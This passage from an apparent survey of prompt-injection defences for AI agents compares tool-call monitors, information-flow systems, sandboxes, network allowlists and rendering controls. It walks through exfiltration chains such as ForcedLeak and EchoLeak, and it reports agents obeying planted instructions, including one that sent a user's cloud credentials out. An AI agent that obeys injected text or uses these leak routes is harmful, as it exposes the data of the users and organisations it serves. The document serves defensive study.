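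OpenAI's models also improved quickly, with the failure rate on its indirect tests falling about eighteenfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. Direct attacks now almost never work. GPT-5.6 Sol already failed on only 0.05% of those that GPT-Red generated. Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because the malicious text sits inside material the agent has to use. The gains also vary within a model family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, a companion to Astra, which imply a failure rate of 2.87%, about fourteen times Astra's.

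The published tests only partly show whether these models would withstand the kind of adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues used against earlier defences. OpenAI's mixed result comes from 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from competitions held months before Astra's release, so nobody had designed them to beat Astra. GPT-Red does adapt, and OpenAI scores its models on scenarios held out from training, but the test attacker is the same as, or closely related to, the one that generated the training attacks. An unrelated attacker using different methods might succeed more often. Anthropic has tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to be effective. This is closer to the test Nasr and colleagues applied, although it too starts from known techniques.

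Comparisons between companies, or even between two cards from the same company, are even less reliable. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Fable 5. The older Opus 4.6 had a 0% attack success rate in coding. Opus 4.8 may be less resistant than Opus 4.6, but a harder test seems the more likely explanation. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time, and companies need something like it for their own figures. The models also keep changing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 eight days later.

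### What a retry is worth

Suppose a model follows 1% of injected instructions, which would have been an excellent result for a browsing agent a year ago. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.01)^n.$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% after 15 attempts, 50% after 69 and 95% after about 300. Anyone who can email the victim can make 300 attempts for almost no money. The attacker might not need to try the same person twice, since one message to each of 10,000 people who use the same assistant would succeed about 100 times.

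Real attempts aren't independent. If they were, an attacker with a 17.8% chance per attempt would pass a 78.6% chance of success on the eighth try, but Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 show that it took 200. Some scenarios evidently resist almost every attempt while others fail immediately. An average failure rate of 1% could therefore mean a 1% chance in every scenario, or that one scenario in a hundred fails every time. In the second case, retrying in a randomly chosen scenario gains the attacker little. But attackers don't choose at random, and one who finds the weak scenario can use it against everyone.

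People who favour defending the entry can accept all this and still argue that making attacks harder is worthwhile. Every chain of this kind needs the model to accept the injected instruction, so making that step harder makes every chain harder. Attackers can't bypass it as they could the longer encryption keys Schneier complained about. On OpenAI's indirect tests, the average number of attempts per success rose from about 27 with GPT-5.6 Sol to about 480 with GPT-6 Astra. An attacker who has to send 480 emails is much easier to notice than one who sends 27, provided that someone logs suspicious messages and reviews the log. Even Nasr and colleagues grant that classifiers are worth deploying, because they block some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

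The cost argument is weaker against an attacker who can practise in private. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a close simulation of the vending machine agent before attacking the real one, so the agent's owner could not have seen the earlier failures. An attacker who can build a good enough copy of a target may need only a few attempts on the real one. Most companies build their agents on models that anyone can rent, which makes such a copy easier to build.

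Automation is also reducing the human effort each attempt takes. In October 2025 people were still better than machines at finding injections. By July 2026 OpenAI had reported the reverse, using a copy of the public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human competitors. Criminals don't have GPT-Red, and OpenAI has used it to make its later models much harder to attack. Still, a defence that is strong only because beating it takes hours of human ingenuity will lose that strength once outsiders have a comparable automated attacker.

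Whether a low failure rate is acceptable therefore depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. For an assistant that summarises web pages, 0.21% may be acceptable. For an agent that can send payments or delete an organisation's files, it probably isn't, and better test scores can't fully provide the assurance it needs. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can fail to break a defence but can't prove it robust. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

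## The case for limiting what the agent's tool calls can do

If some injected instructions will always get past the model, a developer can still limit what a hijacked model can do. For example, a mail tool that accepts only recipients the user has named won't email a stranger, even if an attacker persuades the agent to try.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) calls prompt injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem". Rewording an injection may get it past an input filter, but it doesn't change whether the action is permitted, which is all a check on the tool call has to decide. James Anderson described the same idea in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. His reference monitor is a component that checks every access to a protected resource against a policy. Nobody should be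 able to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and it should be small enough for people to verify.

Tool calls suit this kind of check because they have a fixed structure. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that a call consists of a tool's name and typed arguments, so a rule can test, for example, whether a message is going to Alice. It also argues that all of an agent's outside effects pass through tool calls. That is true of many agents, but not of Copilot in EchoLeak, where the data left when an application displayed the answer.

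### How much a good check can stop

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) measured how often a fooled model leads to an unauthorised action, using two small open models, 13 tasks and 12 tools. The models asked for the attacker's tool call in 64% and 84% of the attack episodes, but the strictest monitor let the attack through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. The attacks were fixed, and combining spotlighting with a detector also reduced the share of episodes in which the models obeyed them, to 12% and 0%.

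The monitor has a clearer advantage when the attacker completely controls the model. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a model that always obeys and tries every attack in their collection. The monitor still blocked every severe action, such as changing a system's configuration. Some unauthorised effect occurred in 23% of episodes, always through an action the agent had permission to take, such as writing a false report or sending an email with a phishing link. Their scale rates these effects as mild because it is based on the tool used and ignores the content, so it may understate the harm of a phishing email.

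The result also depends on how carefully the monitor is written. Aljumaily and colleagues counted how many of 33 variants of their attacks each of four monitors would let through.

| Monitor | Variants let through, of 33 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the task, plus a rule on confidential data | 1 |

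A list of permitted tools offers little protection because the attacker often wants a tool that the user's task also needs. In the simulation, the simple and hardened argument checks performed equally well against an attacker who made one attempt. When the attacker could keep varying the arguments, attacks succeeded against the simple checks in 85% of campaigns and against the hardened ones in 31%. A developer who tested only fixed attacks would have missed this difference.

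### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the agent's work between two models, so that the one with access to tools never reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates CaMeL with a task in which a user wants the agent to find Bob's email address in a work channel and send him a note that the meeting is at 3 pm.

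1. The planner, a language model, reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the note.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program. It fetches the channel's messages and stores them in a variable. The planner never reads them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks it for an email address. It stores the answer in another variable.
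4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the channel's messages, so its record names them as a source.
5. Before sending the note, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. The policy is a short function that examines the arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

The first three steps protect the plan. If a message in the channel contains a planted instruction to delete files, only the quarantined model reads it, and the program contains no step that deletes anything. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that untrusted data can influence which of the planner's branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

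The planted text could still give a false address for Bob, and the program would send the note there. The last two steps are meant to prevent that. A policy can require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source, or that the recipient be allowed to read the contents. In this example, however, Bob's real address also comes from the channel, so a strict policy would block the legitimate note too. In such cases, CaMeL asks the user.

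The latest version of the CaMeL paper reports that the system completed 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Some accounts still quote the 67% figure from the paper's first version, from March 2025. Narisetty and colleagues list the newer figures as results under attack with OpenAI's o3 model.

A seven-point loss would be modest, but the loss depends on the policies. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without attacks, it completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. The runs covered only 16 different tasks, so both figures are imprecise. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished, while a few succeeded with the policies off.

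CaMeL's protection is also limited to what it tracks. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter can miss information that a program reveals by skipping a step. When a program fails, CaMeL retries it from ordinary code that the tracking doesn't cover.

Tracking can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which one agent calls another as a tool. The first agent may treat text as untrusted, but the second receives it as part of its user's request and lets its planner read it. They built an attack that succeeded this way even though every agent ran CaMeL. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL running separately on each agent. A new protocol that sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels reduced this to 0.0%.

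CaMeL's policies also check one call at a time, but some rules concern the order of several calls. For example, a security team may require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses a model checker to test the whole program against such rules before any tool runs. If the program breaks a rule, the planner receives the failing sequence of steps and can try again.

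### FIDES: labels on every piece of data

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, keeps the usual agent loop and adds two labels to everything in it. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

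FIDES can enforce two basic policies. The first allows a consequential tool call only if everything that influenced it was trusted. The second allows data to be sent only if everyone who can read the destination is permitted to read the data. The second policy limits who can receive information when an injection triggers a call, but it doesn't stop the injection from triggering the call.

The first policy, applied directly, would make an email assistant almost useless. After the model read a single message from outside, everything it wrote would count as untrusted, and it could no longer act. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name.

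Costa and colleagues use the example of a user who wants three emails summarised and the summary sent to a colleague on Slack. The planner requests the emails and receives a variable name. It uses an isolated model to summarise the variable's contents, then sends the result, again referring to it only by a variable name. The user's request determines both that a message is sent and who receives it, so a policy can allow the call even though the summary is untrusted. An instruction planted in the emails could make the summary wrong but couldn't change who receives it.

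Sometimes the planner needs information from the text. It can query the isolated model and restrict the answer to yes or no, so an attacker controls at most one bit of what the planner receives. A policy may allow this despite the risk. Garby and colleagues object that an auditor who later reviews such an exception can't easily tell whether it was intended or a leak.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all of AgentDojo's injection attacks, although Garby and colleagues note that this count excludes two attacks that Costa and colleagues considered outside the policies' scope. Without policy checks, attacks worked against every planner in the test, including FIDES. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when using GPT-4o and 16% more when using o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Hiding untrusted text in variables let the agent do work that the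 same policies would otherwise have blocked.

### Progent: a changing list of permitted calls

Progent checks each tool call against a policy before it runs, without changing the agent itself. The policy lists the calls the agent may make, with conditions on their arguments, and Progent blocks everything else. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and proposes changes to it as the task proceeds.

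Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's own Slack account. The agent now needs permission to read mail and post messages. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy can restrict messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule in the policy allows sending email, so the checkpoint blocks the call.

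The attacker might also fool the model that writes the policy. Progent therefore passes each proposed change to an SMT solver, a program that can answer logical questions such as whether one set of rules permits anything another forbids. The checkpoint automatically applies changes that only remove permissions. Any change that adds permissions needs approval, and Shi and colleagues say 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed it. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

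Progent is easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL or FIDES, which require the developer to rebuild the agent or adopt a new planner. But its rules check only an argument's value, not where it came from. If the policy allows payments to any account, Progent will allow a payment to an account number that came from a stranger's email.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent does not address attacks on the agent's text output, and that its guarantees are only as good as its policies. It also warns that malicious tool results may lead the update mechanism to loosen those policies. The solver stops this happening silently, but whoever approves the change must still recognise if it is a bad one.

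### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, proposes a design rule that needs no new software. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval of its actions. Willison's lethal trifecta inspired the list, but the list's last property also includes changes that send no data out.

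Each permitted pair leads to a different design. A travel assistant may read the web and hold the customer's private details if the customer confirms every booking and the assistant doesn't visit web addresses it composed itself. A research assistant may browse freely and fill in forms if its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins. An internal coding agent may change production systems if it reads only material from trusted authors.

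Willison objected to letting an agent combine untrusted input with the power to change state, because this can cause harm even when the agent has no private data. Meta's wording partly answers this, since it counts access to "sensitive systems" as well as private data. An agent that could delete a company's files would therefore arguably have all three properties. But if every system worth damaging is sensitive, the combination is permitted only in sandboxes and test environments, which is where Meta places it in its own examples.

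Pairing untrusted input with private data has a different weakness, because the developer may miss a way for the agent to send data out. Before EchoLeak, a developer who thought of external communication only as sending messages might have put Copilot in this group, overlooking the image address in its answer. The restriction on web addresses in Meta's travel example would deal with one form of this problem, but only if the developer notices the route.

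Meta says that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example because a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't address false statements in the agent's answers. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of giving each component only the access it needs.

### What the tests leave open

Narisetty and colleagues warn that confidence in these systems rests mostly on tests with fixed sets of attacks. Entry defences also looked strong in such tests until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. Narisetty and colleagues say in their abstract that every such system had only static tests, but in the paper itself they name Progent as an exception. Its developers had tried adaptive attacks on the model that writes its policies and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

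Narisetty and colleagues ran a similar test on a weaker agent, built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, using eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then disguised the malicious action as a routine step, hoping that the policy-writing model would authorise it, but success fell to 2.6%. The disguise probably made the instruction less persuasive to the agent as well. In one of the three suites, no attack worked even without Progent. In the other two, Progent reduced the original attack's average success from about 39% to 6%. Protection also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack, from 45% to 27%.

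This was a much milder test than those Nasr and colleagues ran. It used one handwritten attack template, with no automated search for better wording. It also didn't cover attacks that use only calls the policy already allowed, where a deterministic check helps least. Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on this approach, but they still describe the approach's strength against a serious adaptive attacker as unproven.

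In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result for agents that work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Their agent's only tool ran one command per turn, which could edit a file, install software or contact a server. They adapted Progent's rules to shell commands. Moving all of CaMeL was impractical, so they built a simplified check based on it. The table shows the percentage of attacks that compromised each agent.

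| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style check | Adapted Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3 | 31.5 | 35.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7 | 31.9 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5 | 55.2 | 63.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 27.1 |

Neither check produced a measurable improvement. The only change clearly larger than chance was the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the adapted Progent. That version also reduced task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which Nguyen and colleagues recorded task completion. By contrast, Meta-SecAlign, a defence trained into the model, cut attack success by 55% on a small model and 74% on a large one. However, those attacks were fixed, and Nasr and colleagues had already beaten Meta-SecAlign with adaptive attacks.

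INFUSE's scoring may also put checks on tool calls at a disadvantage. A language model reads the record of each run and counts the agent as compromised if the injection influenced the agent's actions or decisions. A monitor could therefore be scored as failing even if it blocks the command that the fooled agent issues. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations of CaMeL and Progent, and the full versions might do better. But many coding agents work through a shell, so a defence that depends on separate tools doesn't yet cover them.

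### Equivalent routes

A shell is hard to police partly because it offers so many ways to do the same thing. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file. It identifies the outcomes that three coding agents could bring about in different modes, and how many participants each outcome required.

OpenCode, one of the agents, has a Plan mode for planning and a Build mode for doing the work. Plan mode restricts the main agent's file-editing tool, but the agent could bring about the same 537 outcomes in both modes, all without the user's participation. Plan mode still let it run shell commands, which can edit files too, and hand work to helper agents with the same shell access.

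Google's Gemini CLI also has a Plan mode, but its version removes the shell. This mode allowed only 76 of the outcomes, compared with 552 in the agent's other modes. In an attack graph, the file editor and the shell are alternatives joined by OR, so a control on only one of them is not a cut set.

Unlike removing a route, requiring approval left almost all of the outcomes possible for OpenAI's Codex, which could bring about 597 of them when it had to ask and all 599 with full access. But with approval required, 279 of the outcomes needed a second participant, either the user or a reviewing model. That protects the user only if the reviewer refuses the harmful requests.

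Chen and colleagues measured what each configuration makes possible, not how often attacks succeed. A mode with 537 reachable outcomes could still be hard to hijack if its model resists injections well. But someone who limits tool calls because the model may be fooled can't rely on that resistance to stop attacks that the limits still allow.

### When the user wants the agent to obey a document

All these systems assume that the user's request shows what the agent is allowed to do. That assumption is less useful when the user asks the agent to follow instructions written by someone else. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must read a text file and make the payment it describes. If an attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request, the agent still does what the user asked, using the right tool, and the attacker receives the money.

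Garby and colleagues encountered this case while testing an agent written in LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for agents. LLMbda tracks the source and secrecy of every value, and they proved its security properties with the proof checker Lean. A program can explicitly endorse untrusted data, which means accepting it for a sensitive use. The planner decides on any endorsements before the agent reads outside material.

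Their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models and 1,296 attacked runs, only two attacks succeeded, both on this payment task. Removing the power to endorse would have blocked both attacks but also made the task impossible. They tried this on two models, and the share of runs completed without attacks fell from 75% to 62.5% on one and from 65% to 54% on the other.

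Tracking where data came from can't resolve this, because the legitimate request and the fraudulent one come from the same untrusted file. To tell them apart, the agent would have to judge whether the request looks suspicious, which is the kind of judgement these systems were meant to make unnecessary. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's developers found the same case and placed it outside their threat model.

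A more open-ended version of the task caused a second problem. When asked to follow a file's instructions precisely, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could turn each instruction in the file into a tool call. The program was fixed in advance, as CaMeL's design requires, but the file's contents determined which actions it took. Two attacks succeeded this way when the policies were off.

Such tasks were a minority of the benchmark. Garby and colleagues classify 97 of the 144 pairings of banking task and attack as easy to stop, because the attacker needs a tool that the user's task would never call. Fixing the plan in advance is usually enough to stop those. The other 47 depend on the policies, and a high overall score may not show how well a system handles them.

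### OpenAI's advice to companies

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) recommends giving an agent authority only for a particular task. It describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Renewing it would prevent delays in processing invoices, and both the supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits. But renewal commits the company to a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to sign. A rule that checks only the payment would allow the renewal. OpenAI recommends that the agent process routine invoices by itself but stop for approval before making a new commitment.

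The guide tells companies to test tools in combination as well as separately, such as a tool that reads sensitive data together with one that sends messages outside the company. A shell with unrestricted network access can also bypass controls on other tools, as OpenCode's shell made the limit on its file editor irrelevant. Tools also change after a company approves them. An update may let a read-only connector write, for example, and OpenAI advises keeping new functions disabled until someone has reviewed them.

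OpenAI accepts that a second model can help by flagging doubtful actions, but says such advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. It wants binding rules enforced as close to the effect as possible. For example, the payment system should enforce spending limits, and the code repository should reject unsafe changes. Both rules would hold whether the agent used its intended tool or a shell command, as long as it had no other way to pay or change the code.

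The guide also warns against relying only on approval of the final action. In its example, an agent reads customers' records and drafts a reply, which an employee must approve before it is sent. By then the agent has already read the records, and the approval doesn't prevent them from being leaked by another route.

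## The case for controlling rendering and outbound data

An attacker can't use stolen data until it reaches a place they can read. Even if an agent follows a planted instruction and opens a confidential file, the theft fails if every route out is closed. Engineers who favour this defence argue that the routes are few enough to list. Ordinary software can close them by checking where a request is going, without judging what an email means.

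Malicious instructions are getting harder to recognise from their meaning. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the injections that work best in practice increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. Outside researchers reported one in 2025 that looked like a colleague's follow-up about a staff restructuring but was meant to make the agent send out an employee's name and address. It worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says filters on incoming text usually miss such messages because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

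Controlling outbound data also works regardless of how the attacker got in. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine task instructions, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had supplied the instruction, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing request or denying the agent access to the credentials.

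Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the trifecta's three capabilities to remove. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a researcher's account of attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, calls it the only part of the system that is "realistically enforceable".

### How displaying an answer sends data

An image in a model's answer is a short code containing an address, which the application requests from a server to display the image. The request includes the whole address, not just the site's name. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log requested addresses. If an injection gets the model to include a document's title in an image address, the server's owner can read the title in the log. This works even if the server returns no picture, and the user may not notice. Link previews carry the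 same risk because the application fetches the page before anyone clicks.

A filter that rejected every URL containing information about the user would block many useful ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of someone in London who asks where to buy a car. ChatGPT might offer a link to a car site's results for London, and opening it would reveal to the site where the user lives. Most users would be happy with that, but not with a link that contained a line from their medical records.

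### Controls on images and links

The simplest control is to stop fetching external images. Google (2025) says its assistant Gemini doesn't display images from external addresses. Microsoft blocked this route deterministically after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it, then blocked some related routes, including certain untrusted links. Users lose some images, but rewording an injection can't make the application fetch one from an external address.

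An application that needs some outside images can use a content security policy to limit which sites they come from. The browser applies the policy after the model finishes writing, so it can block an image that an earlier filter missed. A policy on images doesn't cover links that the user clicks.

The application can redact suspicious or external links from the answer. This works only if the filter recognises every form a link can take, and in EchoLeak Microsoft's filter missed one. Redaction can also fail because of ordinary bugs in the surrounding web page. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a chain in Microsoft 365 Copilot that stole emails and private files after one click. The chain combined an injection with two conventional web flaws, one of them a timing error that let unwanted HTML into the page.

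The application can also ask the user to confirm a link instead of redacting it. ChatGPT shows the full address and warns that it may contain information from the conversation. Confirmation protects the user only if they read the address and recognise what shouldn't be there.

### Checking the exact address

OpenAI considered letting its agents open only links to well-known sites but decided this was not enough. Many reputable sites have redirects, which forward a visitor to another address, so a request that starts at a trusted site may end at an attacker's. A strict list of allowed sites would also produce so many false alarms that people might learn to click through them.

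OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. A separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations or accounts, builds an index of public web addresses. An agent may load an address automatically only if it is in the index. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning. An address that already existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.

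OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address, so the page may still contain false statements or further injections. A related measure, Safe Url, is meant to detect when ChatGPT would send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The user then sees the information and decides whether to send it, or the software blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applies Safe Url to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches in its Deep Research feature.

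Anthropic has a similar rule for the tool that fetches web pages in Claude's chat product, which can't visit addresses that Claude composes. At first, the tool could fetch addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared in a page it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a way to leak data through the last of these permissions. Paul's web pages supplied the links, and Claude's choice of which to follow revealed the user's name, employer and home city. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

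The software had enforced its rule correctly throughout, and Claude never wrote an address of its own. But whoever runs a website can see which pages a visitor opens, and the choice of pages can reveal information even when the addresses contain none.

### Cutting off the network

Rendering controls cover only what an application displays. An agent that runs code can open network connections itself, so its developer also needs network controls.

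The strictest control is a sandbox with no network access. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works this way by default when it runs on the company's servers, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Setup scripts run first, with full internet access, and can download the software the project needs. The connection closes before the agent takes over, so an agent that reads an injection in a bug report cannot send the code to an outside server. On a developer's own computer, Codex's default sandbox also blocks network access until the developer enables it.

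This only helps if the sandbox is really closed, and Copilot's was not in one of the ReLeak chains.

Many tasks need some internet access, and the usual compromise is an allowlist. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes a firewall with a recommended allowlist. A project's owner can extend or drop the list, or turn off the firewall. If the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to its proposed code change, which could alert a reviewer to attempted data theft. Codex offers a preset list of about 70 domains commonly used to build software. Developers can also restrict Codex to request types meant for reading, which blocks ordinary uploads. But a read request still sends a web address, which can contain stolen data, so the choice of domains remains important.

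Something outside the agent's control has to enforce the allowlist. Anthropic's guide to deploying Claude Code securely describes a container with no network connection of its own. Programs inside it can reach the network only through a local channel to a proxy, a program that forwards traffic. The proxy checks each destination against the allowlist and keeps a log. It can also add passwords and keys to requests after they leave the container, so the agent never holds these credentials and can't leak them.

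Encryption limits what a proxy can check. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's lightweight sandbox doesn't decrypt traffic and relies on the destination name the program supplies. A program that misstates its destination may therefore get through. For higher-risk uses, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects each request. This takes more work, because the developer has to make every program in the container accept the proxy's security certificate.

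OpenAI offers a ChatGPT setting called Lockdown Mode that restricts how data can leave the system. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. When the setting is on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. It also disables Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads, and limits images in answers. OpenAI says most people don't need it.

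OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says that injections can still reach the model and make its answers wrong. The setting is meant to stop the last stage of a data theft, but this isn't guaranteed, because data might leave through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The setting also doesn't affect Codex's network access. Willison (2026), usually a harsh critic of products in this field, wrote that the setting "looks really good to me".

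### Checking who receives the data

Blocking unfamiliar websites doesn't stop an email sent through the company's own mail server, so controls on tools that send data have to check the recipient. Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user must approve the text and send it. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* calls this kind of approval the last line of defence. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* also lists user confirmation among Gemini's protections. Google's latest measures include fixed rules on which tools an agent may use in sequence, according to daily.dev's *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, a summary of the company's April 2026 post.

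For apps in Lockdown Mode, OpenAI advises administrators to allow write actions, such as posting or changing a shared document, only if they are confident that nobody untrusted can see the result. If the visibility is broad or uncertain, it advises leaving the action off even when the app is trustworthy. This test is broader than a check on named recipients, which would miss cases such as a comment in a public code repository.

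Checking the recipient can also fail if the developer overlooks what happens when the message is opened. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, could email its own user without approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that these emails could contain external images. When the user opened such an email, the image requests could send data to an attacker, including links for downloading the user's files. Although the emails went to the data's owner, the recipient check needed to be combined with a rendering control.

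### ForcedLeak

The security company Noma found what may be the clearest example of a well-placed outbound control with a bad entry in its list. Salesforce's Agentforce platform lets companies run AI agents on the customer records they keep in Salesforce. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's public website and saves each submission as a lead, or possible customer. Anyone, including an attacker, can fill in the form.

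The chain that Noma named ForcedLeak had five steps:

1. The attacker wrote instructions in the form's description field, and Salesforce stored them with the lead.
2. An employee later asked the agent to process that lead. The agent read the description and followed the attacker's instructions as well as the employee's.
3. The agent looked up data about other leads, such as their email addresses.
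4. It put this data into the address of an image in its answer.
5. The employee's application displayed the answer and requested the image, which sent the data to the server at that address.

Salesforce's content security policy should have stopped the last step, since it allowed images only from listed domains. But Salesforce had left an expired domain on the list, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars. A browser could then send them the data without violating the policy, and the stolen records appeared in their server's log.

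The attack put at risk customers' contact details, sales plans, internal communications and historical records, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Noma rated its severity 9.4 out of 10. According to an article by the technology publisher O'Reilly, the theft looked to every security control like legitimate traffic to a trusted domain, so a monitoring team would have had little reason to investigate.

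Noma's account supports controlling outbound data. In a passage that Salesforce Ben quotes, its researchers called the gap in the policy "essential to the attack's success" and said that theft "would have been impossible" without it. The form accepted the instructions, the model followed them and the agent had access to the records, but a correct list would still have stopped this theft.

Salesforce also broke the chain by restricting outbound data. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, according to Nudge Security's timeline. On 8 September Salesforce took back the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output, and Noma published on 25 September. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) quotes Noma as also blaming the model's inability to distinguish data from instructions. The patches it describes limit where the agent's output can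 go but leave that weakness in place. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* sensibly advises searching existing leads for suspicious instructions, since a planted entry can remain in the database long after the patch.

### Permitted destinations that outsiders can use

Salesforce's mistake was partly administrative, and a company can avoid it by tracking when its domains expire. But data has also leaked through permitted domains that their owners still fully controlled. Reddy and Gujral describe one example, the Teams address in EchoLeak, and Willison has collected several others.

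| Product | Permitted destination | How an outsider could get the data |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Microsoft Teams | A service there forwarded the request |
| Agentforce (ForcedLeak) | An expired domain | Researchers bought the domain |
| Google Antigravity, a coding tool | A request-logging site | Anyone could set up a log there and read it |
| Superhuman, an email program | Google Docs | An online form saved data sent to it |
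| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent | Anthropic's own service for developers | The agent uploaded files to the attacker's account |

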